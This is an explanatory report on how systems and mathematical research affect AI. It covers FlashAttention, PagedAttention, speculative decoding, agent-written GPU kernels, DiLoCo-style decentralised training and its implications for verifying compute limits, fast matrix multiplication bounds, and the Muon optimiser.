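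FlashAttention-4 also takes its remedies from older computing. It computes 10 to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's ordinary multiply-and-add circuits, using a standard trick from numerical software. The trick splits 2ˣ into a whole power of two, which needs only a change to a few bits, and a fractional power, which a short polynomial approximates well. The polynomial is hundreds of times less accurate than the chip's dedicated exponential circuit, but rounding to 16 bits removes nearly all of the difference. The software also skips the rescaling step unless the correction would exceed a factor of 256, and it starts the longest jobs first, a classical rule for sharing work among identical machines. FlashAttention-4 reaches 71% of the B200's peak and runs up to 1.3 times faster than the tested version of Nvidia's cuDNN library.

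*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, draft, September 2026) reports a further average speedup of 7.3% across 24 test cases, although one common type of calculation became 1.5% slower. Gains on any one chip shrink as the software approaches the chip's peak speed, until a new chip with a different bottleneck makes room for more.

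### PagedAttention and vLLM

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token's query has to meet the keys of all the tokens before it. Recomputing those keys and values at every step would be wasteful, so the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. This is the model's working memory for one conversation. Each token needs a key and a value in every layer:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

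Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128. At 2 bytes per number, its key-value cache takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, per token. A conversation of 32,768 tokens therefore takes up about 10.7 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and the parameters occupy 140, so at most 46 such conversations fit at once. This limits how much serving many users together can reduce the chips' idle time.

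Because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, earlier serving software reserved one continuous block of memory, large enough for the longest answer allowed. If the average conversation on those eight chips used only 4,096 tokens, seven-eighths of the reserved space would stay empty, and the chips would serve only 46 users despite having room for about 370. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that only 20.4 to 38.2% of the cache memory in existing systems held data from actual tokens.

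Designers of operating systems had faced this problem with ordinary programs, whose memory needs also change as they run. Tom Kilburn and colleagues at the University of Manchester published a solution in 1962. The operating system divides memory into pages of equal size and gives a program another page whenever it needs one, wherever one is free. A table records where each page is, so the program can use its memory as if it were continuous. When memory runs out, the system moves some pages to a slower disk.

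PagedAttention divides the KV cache into blocks in the same way, normally of 16 tokens each. When a conversation fills its last block, the software assigns it another free one and records the location in a table. A conversation therefore wastes at most 15 token slots, or about 5 megabytes in the Llama example. Conversations can also share blocks. If a user asks for several answers to one prompt, the answers can all use one stored copy of it. The software copies a block only when one answer has to change it, as operating systems do for programs that share memory. In beam search, which develops several candidate sentences at once, sharing saved 38 to 66% of the blocks, depending on the texts.

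To adapt the idea, the team had to write new GPU code that could gather keys and values from scattered blocks, which made the attention step 20 to 26% slower than the best existing code. They also used information that an operating system doesn't have. A conversation needs all its blocks at every step, so their software moves either all of them or none out of GPU memory. It can also delete the blocks and recompute them later from the text, which an operating system can't do with an ordinary program's memory.

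vLLM, the free serving software that the team built on PagedAttention, handled two to four times as many requests as the leading systems at the same delay per token. The main comparison, a system called Orca, was not public, so Kwon and colleagues wrote their own version of it. To be fair to Orca, they also tested a variant with the impossible advantage of knowing every answer's length beforehand, and vLLM still handled 1.7 to 2.7 times as many requests on a set of real chatbot conversations. The advantage nearly vanished for a very large model with plenty of spare memory and short texts, because arithmetic was then the bottleneck.

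Paging helps little in ordinary training, where the size of every matrix is known in advance. But developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from their grades. Faster generation shortens that part of training too.

Companies that run AI models have continued to borrow techniques for managing large computer systems. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, by Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov, describes how the internet company Cloudflare reads prompts on one set of machines and writes answers on another, because reading is usually limited by arithmetic and writing by memory.

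### Speculative decoding

Processors have long predicted which instructions a program will need next and started on them early, discarding the work if the prediction was wrong. In 2022 Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias at Google applied this idea, called speculative execution, to language models. A small model quickly drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This pass takes barely longer than generating a single token, because most of the time goes to fetching the parameters either way. The software keeps the drafted tokens before the first rejected one, and the large model supplies the next token.

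If the large model accepts each of four drafted tokens with a probability of 80%, one pass yields an average of (1 − 0.8⁵)/(1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens. The rule for accepting tokens keeps the probabilities of the final text exactly the same as without the small model. The Google team measured a speedup of two to three times. The speedup shrinks when the chip serves a large batch, because its arithmetic units then have less idle time.

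### AI systems that write low-level code

FlashAttention and PagedAttention both depend on kernels, short programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU. Writing a good kernel used to take rare specialists months. This work suits AI unusually well because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, anyone can run the new code, check that its results are right and time it. In their experiments, language models found an algorithm for spreading work across GPUs that ran five times faster than the best one known. Most of the searches took a few hours and cost at most a few tens of dollars.

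Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an early success, uses a language model to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had made an important matrix kernel for Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so this kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

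A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. The system had taken two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, when earlier efforts had taken people months. It had also designed a circuit for Google's next AI chip. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models.

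Attention itself is a harder test because experts have spent so long optimizing it. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia gave the task to a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent worked for seven days without human help, tried more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. When each token could attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models, the agent's code beat FlashAttention-4 by 5 to 10.5% and Nvidia's own library by 0.4 to 3.5%. When tokens could attend in both directions, the gains on shorter inputs were too small to distinguish from noise. The agent took another half an hour to adapt the code to a design in which several heads share keys and values.

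The agent could learn from the source code of FlashAttention-4, so it improved on an adaptation that people had already made. Even so, this part of the adaptation step now requires a published method, a capable coding model and a chip to test on, rather than months of expert labour.

Later results show larger speedups but are less clear-cut. *FastKernels* (2026) compared agents with the expert-written kernels that companies use, and four of the agents produced code that was 1.6 to 6.6 times faster on average. But when the testers assembled larger components from smaller parts that agents had written, 26 of the 71 winning components gave wrong results. Tests can also overstate how fast the code is. Diario TI's *La IA escribe kernels para GPU* reports that a stricter version of a well-known test, with hidden inputs and a faster program to beat, reduced the best model's average from 1.43 times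 the speed of the standard code to 0.88. The models in that test wrote each kernel in a single turn, without the trial and error that agents rely on.

People still help by choosing the direction. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes leading kernels that contain no code written by people, although people stepped in when the agents got stuck. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) cites a contest in which agents directed by experts did better on every kernel than the same agents working alone. Writing fast kernels is also a narrower skill than research. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the model to be well below the company's own researchers and engineers.

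If agents can write code for each chip directly, AI developers may depend less on general compilers. Barber (2026) raises this possibility in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* but quotes the developers of TVM, an open compiler for AI models, who disagree. They think that without a shared compiler, every agent would have to rebuild the same tools, which would take time and money. So work on compilers would continue to help AI even if people stopped writing kernels.

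### When cheaper running becomes higher capability

None of these methods makes a given model more capable on a given input. FlashAttention computes the same attention as before, apart from rounding, and vLLM serves the same model to more people. But these methods lower costs, which can increase what AI can do if developers spend the savings on longer inputs, more reasoning or more experiments instead of keeping them.

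Longer inputs are the clearest case, because memory limits had made some of them impractical whatever the budget. At 131,072 tokens, the attention table of a single head takes up 34 gigabytes, nearly half the memory of an H100. FlashAttention's memory use grows only in proportion to the length. Dao and colleagues used it to train a small GPT-2 on passages four times as long as usual, in less time than Megatron needed for the usual length. The model's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, fell from 18.2 to 17.5. Earlier transformers had run out of memory or done no better than guessing on Path-X, a test of whether a line connects two points in an image that the model reads pixel by pixel. A transformer using FlashAttention got 61.4% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

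Longer inputs do not always help. In the same paper, scores on a set of court cases rose from 72.2 to 80.7 as the input grew from 512 to 8,192 tokens, then fell to 79.2 at 16,384. But some tasks require long inputs. Zadouri and colleagues mention reasoning over several documents and working with an entire codebase, which coding agents depend on.

Efficiency savings improve a model's ability more directly when they are used for reasoning. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step uses tokens. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model's coding accuracy rises when it is allowed to think for longer. If software becomes twice as fast, a developer can allow twice as much thinking on the same budget.

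The same developer could also let the model try more often. If a model solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts, the probability that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The developer needs a way to recognise the right answer, which exists for most kernels and for formal proofs but not, for example, for legal advice. Returns also diminish, since four more attempts raise the probability only to 83%.

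Savings of this size arrive quickly. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that improvements to one of its software libraries made the same chips up to five times faster in four months at tasks that need quick responses. That figure is a maximum, and Nvidia has an interest in the claim, but even a twofold gain would be like doubling the number of chips for those tasks.

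More efficient systems let researchers run more experiments, which is the slowest way that efficiency improves AI capabilities and perhaps the most important. A researcher who can train a small model in 2.7 days instead of 9.5 can test more than three ideas in the time one used to take. AI agents speed up this process further because they run on the software they improve. Data Science Dojo reports that Claude Mythos 5 made a small model train almost 70 times faster in one of Anthropic's tests. Such a speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code was, and a leading laboratory's code leaves much less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training is a better guide to what one improved kernel contributes to a training run that experts have already tuned.

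These gains weaken a limit on chips more directly than a limit on training FLOP. FlashAttention performs slightly more operations than standard attention, so it does not allow a developer to train more under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. However, a developer limited to sixteen H100s would need 5.7 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at 35% of the chips' peak speed, and only 2.8 years if software raised that to 70%. PagedAttention and speculative decoding mostly speed up inference, which a limit on training does not cover. Faster experiments could still weaken a FLOP limit indirectly, by speeding up algorithmic progress.

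## Training across many distant machines

Limits on chips and training runs are easiest to enforce when the chips are in a few large buildings. Some systems research reduces the need to keep chips together by letting chips in different places train one model over slow connections. The method behind much of this research began as a way to improve phone keyboards without collecting what people typed.

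### Why chips usually train side by side

To train a model on many chips, developers usually give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. After each batch, every group computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter. The groups average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips exchange gradients several times a second.

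A gradient has one entry for every parameter. If a model has 10 billion parameters and each entry takes 2 bytes, every group must send about 20 gigabytes per step. A data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second carries that in 0.4 seconds. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second needs 44 minutes, so over 100,000 steps the sending alone would take more than eight years. If the groups synchronised only every 500 steps, they would each send 4 terabytes instead of 2,000, and the sending would take about six days. But the groups' copies of the model would drift apart between synchronisations, and it is not obvious that anyone can usefully combine them again.

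### Federated averaging

A phone keyboard predicts words better if its model learns from real messages, but those messages contain passwords and private conversations. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed leaving the messages on the phones, training the model there, and sending back only the changes to it. They called this federated learning and presented it as an application of a privacy principle from a 2012 White House report, that companies should collect only the data they need.

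Phones upload slowly, and they can take part only when they are charging and on free wi-fi, perhaps a few times a day. Calculation on the phone costs almost nothing by comparison, so the researchers made each phone do more of it between messages. In their algorithm, federated averaging, a server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy for many steps on its own data and returns the result, and the server takes a weighted average:

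$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here w^k is the set of parameters phone k sends back, n_k is the number of training examples on that phone, and n is the total. A phone with 300 examples counts three times as much as a phone with 100.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can easily produce a useless network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but it was much better than either network when they had started from the same parameters and trained on different data. Federated averaging therefore begins every round from a shared model. It needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a method that synchronised at every step.

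Others had already averaged models inside data centres, for speech recognition and other tasks, but with at most 16 machines on fast networks. A reviewer in 2016 would have recognised the work on phones as AI research, unlike a paper on file compression or sorting. But because the models were small and the method offered a privacy benefit, the reviewer would have had little reason to connect it with the largest training runs.

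### DiLoCo and its successors

Seven years later, researchers at Google DeepMind adapted federated averaging to language models. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, replaced the phones with "islands", groups of chips that have fast connections within the group and slow ones between groups. Each island starts from the shared parameters θ and takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the text. These are the inner steps. The islands then compare where they ended with where they began, and average the differences over all k islands:

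$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

The outer step uses Δ to update the shared parameters. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two islands move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so Δ is their average, 0.08, and plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo adds momentum, which repeats part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that has been falling for several rounds falls further than it would under plain averaging. Plain averaging performed poorly in the team's tests.

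The main test used eight islands, a model of 150 million parameters and 500 inner steps per round. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and number of steps, while communicating 500 times less. Using that compute for eight times as many steps with smaller batches gave a better perplexity of 14.72 but took eight times as long. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity 2.9% worse.

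Those models had at most 400 million parameters. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested larger ones, with 30 inner steps per round. With eight islands, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two islands, the loss at 2.4 billion was no higher than in ordinary training, and DiLoCo also did slightly better than ordinary training at 4 and 10 billion parameters.

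Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so offsetting a 1.1% penalty takes far more than 1.1% extra compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one island to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 islands would need about six times the compute of a centralised run to reach the same loss.

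Later versions also avoid making the islands wait. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, adds a coordinating program that combines updates from whichever islands are ready, mainly to cope with broken hardware. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year, one fails every 26 seconds, and in ordinary training a single failure can stop all the other chips. In a simulation of that case, eight islands spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can carry on without the faulty chips.

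The same team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the company's announcement, reports that models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, against 64.4% for conventional training. The method can also use idle chips and mix old chips with new ones. Brendan McMahan and Daniel Ramage, who had worked on federated averaging for phones, advised the project.

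### Large companies and volunteer networks

Two quite different groups use this research, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) suggests separate names for what they do. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator, although no project yet runs entirely without central services.

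Companies distribute training across sites mainly to get enough electricity. The largest training runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to supply in one place. OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect sites in different regions.

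Individual sites are also still growing. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a gigawatt-scale cluster that Meta built for its Muse models. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Each of those dozen sites would still use hundreds of megawatts, so distributed training by large companies gives inspectors more sites to visit, but the sites are hardly any more difficult to find.

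Decentralised training could use much smaller sites. The table shows four of the largest published runs, with compute calculated at six FLOP per parameter per token:

| Run | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
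| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) combined DiLoCo's inner and outer steps with heavy compression. For every 4,096 parameters, each participant sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, a 146-fold reduction. The software added the unsent changes to later rounds, so most of the information arrived eventually. Participants alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, which kept their chips busy 94.5% of the time.

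The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size, which was trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did better on several other tests. The best model trained over the internet in 2026 therefore roughly matched a centrally trained model from 2023.

### How far behind they are

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest centralised runs, such as xAI's Grok 4. Since 2020, compute had grown about 20-fold a year in decentralised runs and fivefold a year in frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. So far, decentralised runs have not kept up that growth, as Covenant-72B used less than twice the compute of Consilience. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year,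 the gap is now several thousandfold.

There is a similar gap in speed. Epoch AI estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B performed 9 × 10^17 operations a second, about 300 times fewer than a leading data centre. Based on the run's own figures, it seems to have been even slower. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, and each processed 11.8 million tokens in roughly 21 minutes. That works out at 7 × 10^16 operations a second for the whole network, more than 4,000 times fewer than the data centre.

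Home computers contribute even less. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided the layers of their model, Pluralis-8B, among the participants, because a consumer graphics card cannot hold the whole model during training. Over 40 days, 330 machines joined and left the run, most of them with consumer cards. Together they processed about 170,000 tokens a second, as many as nine H100s could at full speed, or about 30 at a realistic 30% of full speed. They also got only 63% as much training from each unit of computing power as a centralised H100 system, so the same run needs about 1.6 times the computing power.

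A company that can afford a data centre therefore has little reason to train over the internet, and volunteer projects have to find their chips elsewhere. Epoch AI considered two precedents for how many chips these projects might find. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second, enough for 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably won't reach the frontier this decade. Both precedents are rough, because protein simulation needs far less communication than training and Bitcoin got its equipment by paying the owners.

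### Research that weakens verification

DiLoCo is mostly meant to match ordinary training, not to beat it. Charles and colleagues did find a loss 0.4% lower than ordinary training's at 2.4 billion parameters when using DiLoCo with a single island, where it saves no communication. Otherwise, the research changes where people can train a model more than how capable the model becomes. A rule covering only research that makes AI more capable would miss most of this work.

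Distributed training matters for restrictions because it affects verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping a rule. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether to do so. Barnett argues that a limit on training compute works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit are safe. Distributed training reduces the need for large clusters, even if the total compute stays the same. Barnett's proposed regime, like the MIRI draft treaty it builds on, would therefore restrict research that advances distributed training.

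Barnett suggests that governments could also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring begins, or ask internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for large runs. These measures would make enforcement more intrusive. A lower size limit, for example, would cover more owners who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Barnett considers advances in distributed training difficult to reverse and progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse. Because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, Barnett recommends acting early.

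The evidence on scale weakens this case but does not refute it. Distributed training runs are thousands of times smaller than frontier runs, but a treaty would set a fixed limit, so that limit is the relevant comparison. Covenant-72B used nearly half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft bans training outright, and nearly 50 times the level at which monitoring starts. But each participant needed at least eight B200s, which have more computing power than the 16 H100s that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, so the draft's rule on chips would have covered them. At the pace of Pluralis-8B, consumer machines would take more than three and a half years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

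For now, the rule on chips provides most of the restriction, and decentralised training threatens it less than better algorithms do. That could change if networks of small machines grew as Epoch AI thinks they could while algorithms kept reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs. Kryś and colleagues add that low-communication methods do not reduce the total compute a model requires, so export controls and other limits on chips would remain useful.

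Restricting the research would also hinder beneficial uses. The same methods keep large training runs going when chips fail and extend the useful life of old hardware. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to help people learn from data that its owners will not hand over, and perhaps to prevent a few companies from controlling AI. A reviewer in 2023 could easily have foreseen DiLoCo's use, since its stated purpose was to train language models on poorly connected chips. Writing a rule for it is harder, because DiLoCo with a plain outer step is federated averaging, the privacy method for phones. A ban on the algorithm would cover both, so a narrower rule would have to depend on the size of the model or the number of chips.

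## Mathematics, algorithms and physics

Federated averaging was a method for training neural networks before anyone applied it to large language models. Results in mathematics and physics start much further from AI, and it is hard to predict which of them will matter to it. A celebrated 2026 theorem is about matrix multiplication, the operation neural networks perform most, but it has not made any of them faster. A modified version of a 1933 routine for inverting matrices has cut the cost of training some very large models. The physics of diffusion led to today's image generators, though this took most of a decade.

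### Fast matrix multiplication

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. For each token, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 performs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations to multiply by its parameters, plus the matrix products in attention. All other steps together add less than 1%. A more efficient way to multiply matrices could therefore lower the cost of almost everything in AI. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025) warn in *All in on MatMul?* that AI hardware and research depend so heavily on matrix multiplication that other approaches may be neglected.

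The ordinary method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or n³ in total. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that this is more than necessary. Two matrices with two rows and columns should take eight multiplications, and Strassen needed only seven. If the entries of the first matrix are a₁₁, a₁₂ and so on, and those of the second are b₁₁, b₁₂ and so on, the top right entry of the product is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen computes it as

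$$a_{11}(b_{12} - b_{22}) + (a_{11} + a_{12})\,b_{22}$$

The two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, which leaves the right answer. This entry still takes two multiplications, plus extra additions, but Strassen uses each product again in another entry. Across all four entries, this sharing saves one multiplication.

The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* explains that the method then applies again inside each block, and the savings multiply. Halving a matrix with 8,192 rows 13 times reduces the number of multiplications from 8^13 to 7^13, a factor of 5.7. For large n, the number of operations grows as n^2.81.

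The fastest possible exact methods for multiplying two n × n matrices take roughly n^ω operations when n is large, where ω is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) traces how decades of work lowered the best known value to 2.371177, the last small step with help from AlphaEvolve. OpenAI then reported 2.258 in September 2026 and 9/4, or 2.25, in October. On 24 November it published a proof that no exact method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the work.

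A product of two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns is a realistic size for AI. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 performs one in each layer when it computes the queries for 8,192 tokens. At that size, the exponents give the following counts:

| Method | Exponent | n^exponent at n = 8,192 | Reduction from n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 5.5 × 10^11 | none |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 9.7 × 10^10 | 5.7 times |
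| Record before OpenAI's results | 2.371 | 1.9 × 10^9 | 289 times |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 6.4 × 10^8 | 861 times |

An 861-fold saving would transform AI, but the exponent alone doesn't guarantee it, because it describes only how the number of operations grows with n. The actual number is n^2.25 times a constant that the exponent leaves out. If that constant is more than about 860 times the ordinary method's, the new method is slower at this size. If it is a million times larger, the new method becomes faster only above 100 million rows, where a single matrix of 16-bit numbers would take up 20,000 terabytes.

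### How large the hidden constant is

OpenAI's October proof did not include an algorithm that anyone could run. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of that month's results, the proof is non-constructive and gives no matrix size at which the method would be competitive. Outside researchers soon filled part of this gap. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*, gave an explicit algorithm, as did Pass. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extended the bound to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

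Pass's version begins with polynomials. Suppose someone wants to multiply one polynomial A by each of several others, P₁ to P_{c+1}, which would normally take c + 1 multiplications. Pass combines neighbouring polynomials first and multiplies A by only c combinations. Multiplying a polynomial by z shifts its coefficients along by one place, and if the results are shifted and added, nearly everything cancels:

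$$\sum_{j=1}^{c} z^{j-1} A\,(P_j - zP_{j+1}) = AP_1 - z^{c}AP_{c+1}$$

When c is large enough, the two remaining products occupy separate stretches of coefficients, so both can be read off. Subtraction then recovers the products in between. The empty stretch between the two can hold part of one more product, so c multiplications yield c + 2 results, but each combined polynomial is one coefficient longer.

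A single application gains little. Pass repeats it in many variables at once, with matrices as the coefficients, so that the gain compounds faster than the extra length. The exponent can then come as close as desired to

$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}$$

With c = 10 this is 2.367, already below the previous record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows.

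Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", computer scientists' term for a method that would be faster only on inputs larger than anyone will ever use. A rough calculation from Pass's formulas suggests that the construction beats even the ordinary n³ method only for matrices with more than 10^60 rows. Each such matrix would have far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Somebody may find a smaller construction, but it would have to be smaller by dozens of orders of magnitude to matter for AI.

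Strassen's much simpler method also works poorly on AI chips. An H100 at full speed takes 1.1 milliseconds to multiply two matrices with 8,192 rows. One round of Strassen's method saves an eighth of that, 0.14 milliseconds, but requires 18 additions of smaller matrices. Memory speed limits the additions, and if all 18 go through main memory, they take about 0.55 milliseconds, four times what the method saves. On these figures, the method would save time only for matrices with more than about 33,000 rows. Careful software can lower that threshold by merging the additions with the multiplications, but the method also loses some accuracy to rounding, and the sum of two 4-bit numbers may not fit into four bits.

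DeepMind reported in 2022 that its AlphaTensor system had found methods that multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster on particular chips. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* suspected that the gain measured on matrices with about 8,000 rows came from compiler quirks. Kasanmascheff recounts in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that in 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, 2% fewer than the 49 that Strassen's method needs. AlphaEvolve gained far more on Gemini's matrix kernel by arranging the work better on the chip.

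The November theorem also limits what future methods could achieve. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that, according to the paper, any exact method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for matrices with n rows, even if additions are not counted. At 8,192 rows, an exact method therefore needs at least about 1/1,700 of the ordinary number of multiplications. The limit does not apply to approximate methods, and neural networks tolerate approximation well. The 4-bit formats in Nvidia's recent chips save time by approximating.

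Maier expects no change to practical computing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* includes a more hopeful assessment, that the 9/4 result could open up a new approach because so much of the world's computing is matrix multiplication. But it also notes that nobody has found a case where the method is faster. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4* (2026) describes an independent rebuild that two separate checking programs accepted.

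### The Fourier transform

The same release settled a similar question about the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), dates from 1965 and takes about N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI proved that the minimum is about N√(log N), apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of log N. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, calculates that for a million samples, log N is roughly 20 and √(log N) is roughly 4.5, so a perfect program would run at most four or five times faster, ignoring constant factors.

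The proof counts only weighted sums of pairs of numbers, not the time spent moving data, which usually determines how fast an FFT runs. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, said OpenAI's earlier, smaller improvement in October beat the FFT only in a "VERY theoretical sense". Other researchers had kept the N log N growth and worked on the constant in front of it. The constant was 5 for the 1965 algorithm, and later methods brought it below 3.8 before Alman and Rao reached 3.75 in *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity*.

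AI would gain little from either, because transformers hardly use Fourier transforms. Some experimental alternatives do use them, such as Hyena, a 2023 design that combines distant tokens with Fourier transforms instead of attention. OpenAI's October result on multiplying very long whole numbers is even less relevant to AI, since neural networks mostly multiply numbers of 4 to 16 bits. Harvey (2026) says in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that mathematicians widely believed the old bound was the best possible.

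### Muon and an old numerical routine

An optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. For most of the past decade the usual choice has been Adam or its variant AdamW, which both adjust each parameter separately according to the size of its recent gradients. In late 2024 Keller Jordan and several collaborators published Muon, an optimiser that works on a layer's whole matrix of parameters at once.

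A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called its singular values. The matrix of proposed changes to a layer usually has a few large singular values and many small ones, so a few directions dominate what the layer learns. Muon keeps the directions but brings all the singular values close to 1. Jordan suggests this works because the weaker directions also matter for learning.

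Finding singular values exactly is slow on a GPU. Muon avoids this with a Newton–Schulz iteration, which uses only matrix multiplication and addition. The textbook version first scales the matrix X so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeats the step

$$X \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}XX^{\top}X$$

Each step changes a singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³ and leaves the directions unchanged. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

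This method derives from one that Günther Schulz published in 1933 for inverting matrices. By the early 1970s, numerical analysts had versions that correct a matrix meant to describe a pure rotation. Aircraft navigation needs such corrections because rounding errors gradually distort the matrix that records the aircraft's orientation.

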